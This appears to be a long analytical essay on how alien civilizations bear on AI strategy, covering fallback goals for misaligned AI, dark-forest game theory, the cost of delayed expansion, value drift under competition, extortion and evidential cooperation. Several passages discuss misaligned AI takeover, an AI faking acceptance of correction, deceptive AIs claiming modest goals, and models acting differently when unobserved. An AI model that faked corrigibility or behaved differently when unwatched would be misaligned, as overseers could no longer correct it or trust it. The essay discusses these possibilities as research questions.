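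Gloor's paper also contains a warning for Plan B, based on an idea from Carl Shulman. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a use for every bit of matter, so it can spare little for anything else. An AI that wants only to protect a single paperclip reaches its goal almost at once, but may still take over galaxies to guard against distant threats. It could then use nearly all its resources for research, defense and simulations, which Gloor expects to cause most of the suffering. A goal that is easy to satisfy may therefore be worse than an ambitious one. To leave space for aliens, the AI has to want little and also not care about making its success ever more certain.

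Riché mentions some traits that might help keep a misaligned AI from expanding into space, such as caring little about the distant future, having a low impact on the world or not valuing its own survival. Developers may train some of these into early systems anyway, to keep them obedient. A misaligned AI might also lack the ability to expand. Killing everyone is easier than doing so and surviving afterwards, especially if AI can do intellectual work before robots can run mines and power stations.

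In that case, work on controlling early misaligned AIs might prevent a takeover by a weak system that would have died with us, only for a stronger one to take over later and expand. Riché thinks this is unlikely to make such work harmful overall. The time gained could also go into alignment. Even in the optimistic scenario, raising the probability of alignment is worth twice as much as raising the probability of Plan B by the same amount.

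*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, a 2025 forum post, proposes alerting other civilizations by radio. Over a billion light years, a radio signal would arrive 250 million years before probes traveling at 80% of the speed of light. But aliens would have to be able to detect the signal from that far away, and they would have to believe it. A commenter thought the real benefit would be that our own AI might behave better if it wasn't sure whether aliens were watching.

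### Would a fallback survive the failure?

Gloor wrote about goals that programmers specify directly. Today's leading AI systems learn their behavior in training, so they would have to learn a fallback too. The training that failed to give an AI the right main goal could also fail to give it the right fallback.

Finnveden makes a closely related point in a comment that Riché quotes. Developers will train AIs not to disempower humanity, so if an AI does it anyway, that is evidence that the developers had little control over its values. Suppose training works properly in 80 of 100 possible AIs, which learn both the main goal and the fallback. In the other 20, the main goal goes wrong, and only 4 of them learn the fallback. Tests on all 100 would find the fallback in 84% of them, but only 20% of the AIs that need it would have it.

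A convincing experiment would therefore have to test the fallback in a model whose main goal has gone wrong. Researchers could train a fallback into a model, deliberately corrupt its main goal, and check whether the model still turns down chances to gain resources when it believes nobody is watching. They would also need to repeat the test after further training and with more capable models. Asking a model about its goals would tell us little, since a deceptive AI could also claim to have modest ones.

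Riché suggests training an AI from the start toward the values we would want a misaligned AI to have, and replacing them with more ambitious ones only after it has shown that it accepts correction. An AI that resisted correction would then keep the original, more modest values. This is a clever use of an AI's tendency to protect its goals, which is usually a danger. It still depends on the first stage of training working, and on the AI not faking its acceptance of correction to get the more ambitious values.

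A fallback could also hold back an aligned AI. In the optimistic scenario, keeping an aligned AI at home loses 0.5 per unit of probability, the same amount we gain by stopping a misaligned one. In the pessimistic scenario, the loss is about 0.985, or 66 times the gain. But if people still controlled the aligned AI, they could notice that it was refusing to expand and fix the problem, and a delay of a few years would lose almost nothing on this scale.

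## Do alien rivals give a reason to build AI or expand sooner?

Taking longer to align AI probably delays Earth's expansion, which could look dangerous if aliens want the same galaxies or might attack us. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé makes the strongest case for hurrying.

### Alien AI as a threat

Naudé reasons that if intelligent species tend to build self-improving AI, any advanced civilization we meet will probably be an AI, possibly with a head start of hundreds of millions of years. We could solve alignment on Earth and still face an AI whose goals we could not influence.

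Naudé gives two reasons to fear an alien AI. The first is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu in which civilizations are like hunters who creep through a forest and shoot anyone they find. They shoot because they can't be sure what others want, and because a harmless neighbor may later overtake everyone else in technology. The second is what Naudé calls the Galactic Colonization Imperative. Every planet's resources are finite, and a civilization that doesn't claim its neighborhood may lose it to others, so an alien AI has a motive to take Earth before we spread.

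Naudé concludes that we should speed up AI development as a precaution, because we may need advanced AI to detect aliens and defend ourselves. Naudé argues that an alien AI may eventually wipe us out if we don't have artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that having it would give us at least a small chance of survival. But this argument supports having AGI eventually and gives little reason to want it a few decades sooner.

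### Why striking first wins

Naudé supports the dark forest hypothesis with two simple games. In the first, Earth decides whether to broadcast a signal. If it does, nearby aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. Replying and staying silent are worth zero to both sides, while a strike destroys Earth and gives the aliens a positive payoff for removing a possible threat. The aliens would therefore strike, so Earth does best not to broadcast.

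In the second game, the aliens have already noticed Earth. If they hold back, Earth can strike them and collect the same positive payoff. The aliens expect Earth to do this, so they strike first.

These results follow directly from the payoffs. Contact has no value in the model, so the aliens lose nothing by destroying a civilization they could have traded with or learned from. A strike always works, never brings retaliation and doesn't otherwise reduce the attacker's payoff. Naudé mentions that an attack might reveal the attacker's location, but leaves this risk out of the payoffs.

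If the aliens care only about their own survival, they should strike when striking is less likely to get them destroyed than holding back. In Naudé's second game, striking carries no risk and holding back means certain destruction. But if striking carried a 5% risk of fatal retaliation, and there were only a 1% chance that Earth would attack, they would do better to hold back. Nobody knows the real figures, though the chance of an attack from Earth is zero at present because we have no weapon that could reach another star.

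PBS Wisconsin's *Dark Forest* presents a popular version of the argument, in which destroying another civilization is always best because ignoring or answering it could lead to an infinite loss. But if there is any chance of retaliation, striking could also lead to an infinite loss, so the argument no longer favors it.

Fear can still cause a war that neither side wants. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, call this a Hobbesian trap and use a two-player model to apply it to first contact, where the two sides may be unable to communicate. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, reply that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen, and that something may be keeping them from attacking each other.

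*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of this decision and finds that ten assume the players know of every civilization out there. Naudé's games make the same assumption. To show how much the assumption matters, Dam uses an example that should favor striking, in which a neighbor is certain to keep attacking. Of three periods, a civilization that strikes is alive at the start of 2.63 on average, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing.

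The game could also include a third civilization that nobody has noticed. It would destroy the aggressor whatever we did, then help us if we had held back and attack us if we had struck. In that case, holding back is better by almost 0.9 periods. Striking is sure to be the better bet only if the chance that some unseen party acts is below about 45%. If the game continues for 200 periods after the first, that threshold falls to about 4%.

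A case for striking first needs an assumption about who else might be watching, and Naudé's games don't include one. But Dam doesn't show that peace is safer, because unseen civilizations could also punish restraint. Dam's result also doesn't apply to a civilization that knows it would be destroyed unless it struck first.

Even if the dark forest hypothesis is true, it is mainly a reason to hide. Building AI faster doesn't make Earth harder to see, and the economic growth Naudé recommends could make it more visible.

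### A rival with a long head start

If an alien AI is ten million years ahead of us, building our own a century sooner reduces its lead to 9,999,900 years, a difference that is very unlikely to decide a war.

Naudé cites an estimate that we will meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years. If hostile aliens will arrive at a random time before then, the chance that they arrive in any particular century is one in 5 million. Even if having AGI a century sooner would certainly save us from an attack in that century, hurrying would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of our own AI destroying us by more than one in 5 million. Naudé accepts that nobody had solved alignment when the paper appeared.

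An older neighboring civilization that expands would also probably be here by now. At a tenth of the speed of light, probes could cross the Milky Way in about a million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that spreading between galaxies is feasible too, which makes the absence of visitors more puzzling.

Naudé's two arguments are in tension, because the stronger the drive to colonize, the harder it is to explain why no old civilization has reached us. One of Naudé's explanations is that colonization spreads unevenly and leaves large regions empty, including ours. But a civilization that has passed us by for millions of years has no obvious reason to come this century. Another is the Great Filter, some step that almost no civilization gets past. Naudé suggests that the filter might be superintelligent AI itself, in which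 case hurrying to build it would be a very dangerous way to guard against aliens.

A silent alien AI could still be waiting nearby, ready to destroy rivals while they are young. But Earth's air has contained oxygen, a possible sign of life detectable from far away, for more than two billion years, so an AI determined to prevent rivals from arising would have had plenty of time to act.

We might get little warning of an attack. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a vessel traveling so close to the speed of light that its signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does. The paper argues that civilizations living at such speeds have strong reasons to hide or to destroy rivals preemptively. In its example, a year outside passes in less than an hour on board, so new enemies could appear very quickly by the travelers' clocks, a concern that doesn't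 apply to people living on Earth.

Over intergalactic distances, even a small gap between the travelers' speed and the speed of light gives a long warning. If an expansion starts a billion light years away and moves at 99% of the speed of light, its first light reaches us ten million years before it does. We see no such expansion now, so if we could recognize one, any that started that far away is at least ten million years from arriving. (This doesn't help against a civilization that hides. Ord points out that one could put off visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer warn anybody.)

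### The cost of delay

If we delay, we could lose some galaxies to aliens who reach them first, even if those aliens never attack. We can estimate how much we would lose.

Suppose Earth and a neighboring civilization both expand at speed *v*, and would meet at a distance *R* from Earth. If Earth starts *t* years late, the neighbor gains ground during that time and the border ends up *vt*/2 closer to us. If we have neighbors like this in every direction, our territory is roughly a sphere of radius *R*. Shrinking its radius by a small percentage shrinks its volume by about three times that percentage, so the fraction we lose is about

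3*vt*/(2*R*).

If *R* is a billion light years and *v* is close to the speed of light, a century's delay would reduce our territory by about one part in 6.7 million.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This might not delay Earth's expansion at all. If it delayed expansion by the same six weeks, Earth would lose about 2×10⁻¹⁰ of the territory.

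The cost is higher if our neighbors are closer, as this table shows.

| Distance to the border | Lost after six weeks | Lost after a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 light years | 1 part in 5,800 | 1 part in 7 |
| 50,000 light years | 1 part in 290,000 | 1 part in 330 |
| 1.25 million light years (halfway to the Andromeda galaxy) | 1 part in 7 million | 1 part in 8,300 |
| 200 million light years | 1 part in 1.2 billion | 1 part in 1.3 million |
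| 1 billion light years | 1 part in 5.8 billion | 1 part in 6.7 million |

The last two rows are closest to the distances in the Hanson model. Even these figures overstate the loss of value if the neighbors would do something good with the galaxies they take from us.

Even a tiny increase in the chance that our AI has good values can outweigh this loss. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI running the expansion has good values, and that otherwise it produces nothing of value. With the border a billion light years away, a century's delay is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than 0.0000075 percentage points. If the delay raises the chance to 51%, the expected gain is over 130,000 times the loss. A six-week delay is worthwhile if it turns a bad outcome into a good one in more than about one case in 12 billion.

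Some delays could still be unwise, because the extra time might not improve alignment and something else could destroy us while we wait. If other dangers have a one in 10,000 chance each year of ending all intelligent life from Earth, waiting a century loses about 1% of the future in expectation, which is over 60,000 times as much as the lost territory. So the case for or against a delay depends almost entirely on what happens on Earth.

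### Faster ships beat earlier ones

The formula assumes that both civilizations travel at the same speed. If waiting lets us build faster probes, we may end up with more space than if we had left at once. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) calculates that for a journey of a billion light years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster by about one part in a billion.

For example, suppose one fleet leaves now at 95% of the speed of light and another leaves a million years later at 99%. The second fleet overtakes the first after about 24 million light years. The first fleet gets to everything closer than that first, but that region is only about a hundred-thousandth of the volume within a billion light years.

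*To reduce astronomical waste*, a LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, reaches the same conclusion. A typical probe flies for several billion years, so waiting a million years to make it 0.1% faster would still get it there sooner. Commenters objected that rivals could settle the space around us while we were doing research, then block our probes or copy our technology. This objection is fair but applies only to rivals who can reach us before we leave.

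Several commenters also suggested settling nearby systems first and using their resources to develop faster probes. Sandberg's calculations support this for long journeys. A civilization can therefore start expanding locally without rushing to the most distant galaxies.

### Astronomical waste

People who want to expand quickly often cite Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many people could be living around stars whose energy now goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, and advanced computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ lives at once. Each century of delay loses roughly that many potential lives, or 10²⁹ per second. Even if only biological humans count, with ten billion of them around each star, the loss is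 more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

Naudé uses the figure of 10³⁸ as part of the moral case for expansion. But Bostrom goes on to argue that safety should come before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while we can realistically change the date of expansion only by years or decades. Reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. (A forum wiki entry, *Astronomical waste*, notes that people now mostly use the phrase for the loss if we never expand or expand badly, rather than for the cost of delay.)

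The conclusion is different for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Those people might benefit enormously from advanced technology, but only if it arrives before they die. Bostrom thinks someone with this view should weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. This can be a serious reason to hurry, but it has nothing to do with aliens.

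Delay also loses us galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps moving them out of reach. Ord calculates that we lose about three a year, or thousands of stars every second. This is only about one part in 5 billion of what we could reach, so Ord thinks we don't really need to rush. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves our chance of success, or the quality of what we do in each galaxy, by more than one part in 5 billion.

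At that rate, it takes 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable universe. If rivals are a billion light years away in every direction, we lose 1% of our territory in about 7 million years. Delay then shrinks our share about seven times as fast, but the loss is still tiny on a human timescale. We can't simply add the two losses, because in a crowded universe others would have taken most of the galaxies at the edge anyway.

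If dark energy weakened enough to end the acceleration, we might lose no galaxies this way. If it grew stronger, the expansion of space could eventually tear galaxies apart, and civilizations would have less time. That would be a better reason to hurry than anything in Ord's main calculation, but a delay of a few decades would still be small unless the end were very near.

### Looking dangerous

Rushing to expand could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) warns that aliens who see us as rapidly expansive might strike before we become a threat. Even aliens who value all civilizations might destroy ours because they expected us to destroy others.

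Baum and colleagues think such a strike would be most likely early in our expansion, because a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. This is a reason to expand quickly only if we can spread out before the attackers respond. Aliens 1,000 light years away would need at least 1,000 years to see what we are doing and another 1,000 to reach us. With about 2,000 years to prepare, saving a few decades would rarely matter. Aliens 20 light years away could respond in 40 years, but a rapid expansion might alarm them before it protected us.

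The paper gives no probabilities. It recommends keeping messages cautious and looking less expansive. It even mentions cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which aliens might detect in our atmosphere, though it acknowledges much stronger reasons for cutting them. Naudé repeats the warning about looking expansive but also recommends growth and expansion into the galaxy. Following both recommendations would require expanding in secret, and Naudé doesn't explain how.

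### When hurrying would matter

A century's delay would matter if a rival were very close, as the top rows of the table show. But if that rival is already expanding, it must have started recently. A civilization 2,000 light years away that spreads at nearly the speed of light would already be here unless it had set out within about the last 2,000 years. On a timescale of billions of years, that would be an extraordinary coincidence. It would be just as much of a coincidence if a nearby civilization had stayed home for a long time and were about to leave now.

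Expanding sooner could also matter if the first civilization to start could take over all its rivals' territory. Sandberg assumes a weaker advantage, that whoever claims resources first can keep them, since the owner could destroy them rather than let an invader benefit. The formula for the losses from delay already includes that weaker advantage.

Suppose 40 rivals will start expanding at random times over the next 500 million years, and the first to start wins everything. The chance that at least one starts in a given century is about one in 125,000. Even in this extreme case, waiting a century is worthwhile if it increases our chance of good AI values by more than one part in 125,000, for example from 50% to 50.0004%. Hurrying would make sense only if we had specific evidence that a rival was about to start. Naudé also recommends more research into why we see no aliens. This seems a much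 better precaution than faster AI, because it could give us that evidence without making our AI more dangerous.

A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a competitor matters only if it is close enough to stop you while you are still thinking. The only competitors we know of that close are other people. Governments and companies developing AI may be only months apart, and the first to succeed could have a lasting influence on what expands from Earth. That can be a reason to hurry, or to agree with the others to slow down, and it would be just as strong if we were alone in the universe.

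## Would competition with aliens force an AI to give up humane values?

An AI that starts expanding a century late loses almost nothing, but one that cares about anything besides expansion could expand more slowly in every century. Suppose one kind of colony puts all its resources into founding new colonies and founds ten. Another kind uses a tenth of its resources to make its inhabitants happy and founds nine. After five generations the first kind outnumbers the second by 1.7 to 1, and after fifty by almost 200 to 1. If some aliens are like the first kind, it may seem that we have to build an AI like them too.

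### Why happiness could be a handicap

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how competition could eliminate humane values among our own descendants. If people could run their minds as software, those who bought cheap modules for arithmetic, language and even personal decisions might outcompete those who did their own thinking. The result could be a rich, sophisticated economy with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario, workers stay conscious but do only drudgery, because humor, love and music no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom calls those who keep such pursuits "eudaemonic agents". He argues that we have no good reason to be confident that they won't be outcompeted, though he doesn't predict that they will be.

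Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and expanding into space wouldn't relieve competition for resources for long. Even if a civilization expands at the speed of light, its resources can't keep up with an exponentially growing population. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, recounts the worry that AIs may multiply until competition eliminates every value that doesn't help them spread.

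Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could tax ruthless agents and subsidize eudaemonic ones, but only if it has no outside competitors. A local power that spends on happiness falls behind neighbors that don't, so selection starts again between the powers. Alien civilizations would be such neighbors, so an AI that ended all competition on Earth might still face it a billion light years away. Bostrom adds that powers that expect to be outcompeted may cut back on eudaemonic activities early, so an AI could become less humane just because it believed in aliens.

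### Selection at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how competition would affect colonists in space. They land at an "oasis", such as a star, grow there, and launch "seeds" toward other oases, which belong to whoever lands first. If colonists at the front of the wave of colonization could keep up with it and still multiply, some could give up a little of that growth to travel faster and form a new front. This continues until they have no growth to spare, so at the very front, only one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives, on average, to settle another.

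Colonists at the front come to value whatever keeps them there. If those who fall behind keep the same preferences, they rush to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

Competition could force an AI to give up humane values only if colonists' values differ or change and colonies are free to act on them. Nobody can enforce ownership of empty oases. The wave of colonization also has to travel long enough for selection to have an effect, which is doubtful between galaxies. Sandberg points out that Hanson's colonists settle at short distances and so go through many generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes Armstrong and Sandberg's alternative, in which a single solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe sends copies of itself to every star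 there.

That takes only two generations, and in the opening example, the pure expanders would then lead by 1.2 to 1. If colonists stopped to build new ships every billion light years, they would go through about 16 generations before reaching the edge of the reachable universe, and the lead would grow to about 5 to 1. On the Hanson model's estimates, they would meet their neighbors after one or two generations. Selection could be much stronger inside a galaxy if colonists spread from star to star, because crossing 100,000 light years in hops of ten light years takes 10,000 generations.

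Wei Dai asked Hanson in 1998 whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, which might leave their interiors relatively untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said it would take a model to find out. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". A single AI in charge of Earth's whole expansion could coordinate about as well as anyone can, at least within its own territory.

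### Expand first, enjoy it later

A humane AI could also do exactly what its rivals do until there is nothing left to claim. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) presents the general form of this idea for competition between people and misaligned AIs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that wins them about as much "flexible influence", which they can later use for whatever they value. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the example of a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants paperclips. They can behave identically until the end, when the utilitarian creates happiness and the AI makes paperclips.

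Carl Shulman argues that kind colonists can expand through space almost as fast as ruthless ones. A probe has to carry engines, fuel, shielding, an AI, star maps and a huge library of technology. An instruction to create happy lives once the expansion is over might add a billionth to the stored data and far less to the total mass. The instruction could even be to obey orders that arrive later. The reachable universe is too small for the slight loss of speed to be decisive, though it eventually would be in endless space.

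Both kinds of colonists might burn resources for extra speed early on. But the benefit shrinks as fewer galaxies remain unclaimed, and humane colonists can stop doing this well before the end. Hanson agreed in a comment that this could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

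### When copying a rival doesn't work

Carlsmith worries most about "locusts", rivals that value consuming resources for its own sake. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip AI would rather use the galaxy to make paperclips. It and a humane AI could therefore both gain by agreeing to slow down, but locusts have no reason to accept such a deal.

If locusts, which burn resources to expand faster, spread 1% faster than we did from every side, our territory would be about 1.5% smaller than if they had only matched our speed. This assumes that everyone started at the same time and nobody could take territory from anyone else. We would still have the other 98.5%, with its resources unburned. If our probes traveled at 99% of the speed of light, no rival could be more than about 1% faster. At 80%, though, we could lose about 30% of our territory to rivals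 who traveled at nearly the speed of light. Speed therefore matters, but an AI can build fast probes without giving up its concern for anyone's welfare.

Christiano accepts that the assumption can fail in other ways. Most obviously, people can't copy a misaligned AI's strategy if they can't align an AI of their own. People who care less than their rivals about the long run will also end up with less influence over it, though Christiano expects this to be a one-time loss. Others may mistakenly decide to hand their resources to a misaligned AI. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value, and that an AI that defers to its users will be held back by their mistakes.

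Carlsmith adds that good agents may refuse to lie or steal, may have fragile humans to protect, and may devote more resources to keeping their values from drifting. Most of these handicaps matter mainly while people and AIs are still competing for control of Earth. An AI that has filled a million galaxies doesn't have to persuade voters, and protecting a few planets of humans would take a tiny share of its resources. It might still be unwilling to do terrible things to win, and it would still need to keep its goals stable.

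### Successors that nobody had time to check

Tomasik reports a suggestion about this last problem from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. Even if a single AI controlled Earth, the prospect of alien competition might push it to build more powerful successors before it could verify that they fully shared its goals. Its values could then drift even if no aliens ever arrived.

If an AI redesigns itself 50 times before it expands, and each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving its goals, those goals have a 61% chance of surviving all 50. At 99.9% per redesign, the chance is 95%. If the extra checking needed to reach 99.9% took ten years each time, the AI would start expanding 500 years late. With the nearest border a billion light years away, it would lose about one part in 1.3 million of its territory. An AI that understood these numbers and cared about its goals wouldn't hurry. The danger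 is an AI that overestimates how close its rivals are, or one whose designers taught it that falling behind is the worst thing that can happen.

Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" for agents who modify themselves. Before changing itself, the agent gives someone it trusts, perhaps a copy of itself, the power to undo the change if the original agent would not have approved of the result. Error-correcting codes can make copying errors extremely rare. Bostrom is less confident about preventing changes that come from learning or from combining new abilities in unexpected ways.

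To keep distant colonies loyal, a singleton could give every probe a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to its offspring. It could also delay colonizing until it knew how to do this reliably. If it sent one probe to each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies and one in a billion still went wrong, about 20 galaxies would end up with an AI that had other goals. That would hardly matter unless those AIs could conquer the other galaxies.

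### Attack and defense

So far we have assumed that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. The philosopher Phil Torres expects a much more violent future, in which civilizations fall into the Hobbesian trap and attack each other out of fear. Torres expects humanity's descendants to split into many species and was writing mainly about conflict among them, but the same fear could arise between us and aliens.

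Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. They have their supplies at hand and can concentrate their forces, while an attacker has to send everything across interstellar space. Anyone who only wants resources can find billions of undefended stars. Defenders could also deter an attack by threatening to destroy the resources, as Sandberg assumes.

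Ćirković also dismisses the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would require about 6×10⁵⁰ joules, the total mass-energy of more than 3,000 Suns, and take tens of millions of years or more.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker could kill everyone in a galaxy and leave the stars intact. Threatening to destroy the resources also deters only attackers who want them. Torres's attackers act out of fear, so they would be satisfied even if the resources were destroyed. The argument from distance is better, since it applies whatever the attacker wants. Ćirković makes an exception for cases where one side has vastly better technology, which he thinks is possible when humans meet aliens. But if technology has a ceiling, two civilizations that have each developed for hundreds of millions of years should both be close to it. The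 exception is most worrying if the meeting happens soon, when an AI from Earth would have had little time to develop.

How much a humane AI would have to give up depends on how strong an attacker must be, relative to the defender, to win. If an attacker needs ten times the defender's strength, a civilization can hold off an equally rich neighbor that spends everything on weapons by spending a tenth of its own wealth on defense, which leaves the rest for whatever it values. If an attacker needs only equal strength, the civilization has to spend everything on defense. If an attacker needs only a tenth of the defender's strength, even that won't save it, and the survivors will be the civilizations that struck first.

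One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defense has the advantage in most respects, and concluded that unrestrained competition with locusts might lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter also raised the possibility that even a weak group could destroy everything by triggering vacuum decay, a collapse of space into a lower energy state that ordinary defenses couldn't stop. Ćirković considers it pure speculation whether such a collapse is possible. Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people tell him that defense wins in space.

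### What to build into an AI

An AI that wants to compete without giving up its values must be patient enough to put off most of what it wants until the expansion slows. Its goals must survive copying and redesign, and it must be able to defend what it holds. It doesn't need to want expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith warns that competition already pushes agents to treat useful things like power as ends in themselves, and designing an AI that way would mean giving up from the start the values we were afraid of losing later.

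Patience isn't necessarily a weakness even in Hanson's model. Hanson finds cases where colonists who care only about staying competitive should wait to launch until growth at home slows down. (Buhler's exception for suffering caused by the expansion itself still applies.)

We can be fairly confident that the race for empty galaxies wouldn't force an AI to give up humane values, because the speed of light limits how much faster a ruthless rival could expand. We are much less sure whether goals can stay stable for billions of years, and whether attack or defense would have the advantage is close to guesswork. Carlsmith accepts that if we met fully grown power-maximizers, we would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race, though he thinks life is probably so rare that we would meet nobody.

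An AI will be able to learn far more about weapons and distant galaxies than we know now. If it cares about welfare and learns that attack is easier than defense, it can still decide to arm itself, provided it finds out in time. But an AI built to value only expansion would have no reason to become humane if it learned that defense is easier.

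## How should an AI's values treat other civilizations?

An AI that still has humane values when its territory meets an alien civilization's must decide how to treat the aliens. They will probably want different things than the AI does, which gives both sides something to trade.

Suppose our AI and an alien AI each hold 100 galaxies. The alien AI doesn't care about suffering, and the most efficient way to run its computations causes a great deal of it. Running them without suffering would use an extra 2 galaxies' worth of computing power. Our AI would give up as many as 30 galaxies to prevent that suffering, so both gain if it hands over any amount between 2 and 30 in exchange for the change. If it hands over 10, the alien AI has a net gain of 8 galaxies, and our AI gives up a third of what the change is worth to it.

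The deal would be hard to enforce. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), a LessWrong post, points out that a civilization may be unable to verify what its neighbors do far from the border. Our AI should still pay if it thinks there is a better than one in three chance that the aliens will keep their word. (The chance has to be about 39% if cheats would use the extra galaxies to cause more suffering.)

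The two sides could also fight. If a war would destroy a fifth of the 200 galaxies and give each side an even chance of winning the rest, each would get 80 on average. Both would therefore prefer peace at any border that leaves each with more than 80.

Spite makes peace harder to reach. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as wanting to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. If the alien AI counts each galaxy we lose as half as good as one it gains, war looks less bad to it, and it will fight unless it gets at least 93 galaxies. If our AI is just as spiteful, the range of splits that both accept shrinks from 80–120 galaxies to 93–107. A small misjudgment of the other side's strength could then start a war.

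An AI that values each additional galaxy less than the last has more reason to avoid war. If the value it creates grows with the square root of the number of galaxies it holds, the war is worth no more to it than 40 guaranteed galaxies, so it would accept any border that left it more than 40. But a neighbor who knew this could push for a border much more favorable to itself.

### Threats

If our AI offers other civilizations resources to stop causing suffering, it also gives them an incentive to cause it in the first place. An alien AI might threaten to create millions of tortured minds unless ours hands over some galaxies, and the threat would work only on an AI that cared about suffering.

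Suppose aliens threaten to torture minds unless our AI gives them 10 galaxies, and carrying out the threat would leave them 1 galaxy worse off. If the AI gives in half the time, each threat gains them 4.5 galaxies on average. If it gives in less than one time in eleven, they lose on average. A policy of refusing can prevent threats, but only if the aliens know about it before they commit themselves. If they don't, the AI's refusal may cause great suffering for the minds they torture.

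Finnveden's *Project Ideas* (Forethought, 2024) suggests experiments with surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra concern that hardly affects an AI's ordinary behavior but gives threateners a different target. For example, the AI might come to hate glass pyramids of a certain size as much as it hates torture. Aliens who wanted to extort something from it could then threaten to build pyramids instead of torturing anyone, and carrying out the threat if talks broke down would do little harm.

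The AI would have to really hate the pyramids, or the aliens would go back to threatening torture. It would also have to keep this surrogate goal when it redesigned itself. Forethought proposes testing whether today's language models can adopt surrogate goals and whether they try to preserve them when designing their successors.

### Cooperation without contact

Most civilizations in a very large universe are too far away for us ever to trade with or fight. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that we can still cooperate with some of them, an idea now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

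It starts from a game based on one that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried on 20 people. Each player privately chooses either to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or to defect, which gives the defector $5. Whatever the others do, you earn $5 more by defecting. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

If the other players think as you do, your choice tells you something about theirs. Cooperating is worthwhile if it raises your estimate of each other player's chance of cooperating by more than about 13 percentage points. (In Hofstadter's original experiment, 14 people defected and six cooperated, some of them for unrelated reasons.)

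Oesterheld applies this to the universe as a whole:

1. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of civilizations we can never affect.
2. Some people in those civilizations care about what happens everywhere, including here, and many of them want different things from us.
3. Some of them reason about choices like this one as we do, so our choice is evidence about theirs.
4. We can sometimes do a lot for their values at little cost to our own, and they can sometimes do the same for us.
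5. If we take those opportunities, we should expect more of them to do so too, and everyone's values do better.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, a person who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little of it is left. This person can either reduce it by one unit or create 100 units of value for people who care about art, science and happy societies. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of art, war and miserable animals, and could easily relieve a lot of suffering. If the two make decisions in similar ways, each does better by helping the other's cause.

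Civilizations don't have to return help directly to those that help them. We might help the values of a civilization that can do nothing for ours, while a third civilization, whose values we can't help, helps us.

A causal decision theorist would not cooperate with civilizations we can't reach, because nothing we do here can influence what they do. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, as do some other theories that take into account links between agents' choices. No experiment can settle the dispute, because even if you and your exact copy both cooperated and both profited, a causal decision theorist would say that your copy would have cooperated anyway and that you could have earned more by defecting.

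ECL also requires our decisions to be correlated with those of people who have different values. Correlation with exact copies of us is enough to make a total consequentialist act as if the universe is crowded, but it isn't enough for ECL, because copies share our values, so we have nothing to trade with them.

### Are the links strong enough?

Oesterheld argues that weak links between our decisions and other agents' decisions are enough because there are so many agents. If our cooperating makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more of them to do so. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, adds that with so many mostly independent chances, some will almost certainly succeed, so the argument doesn't rely on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

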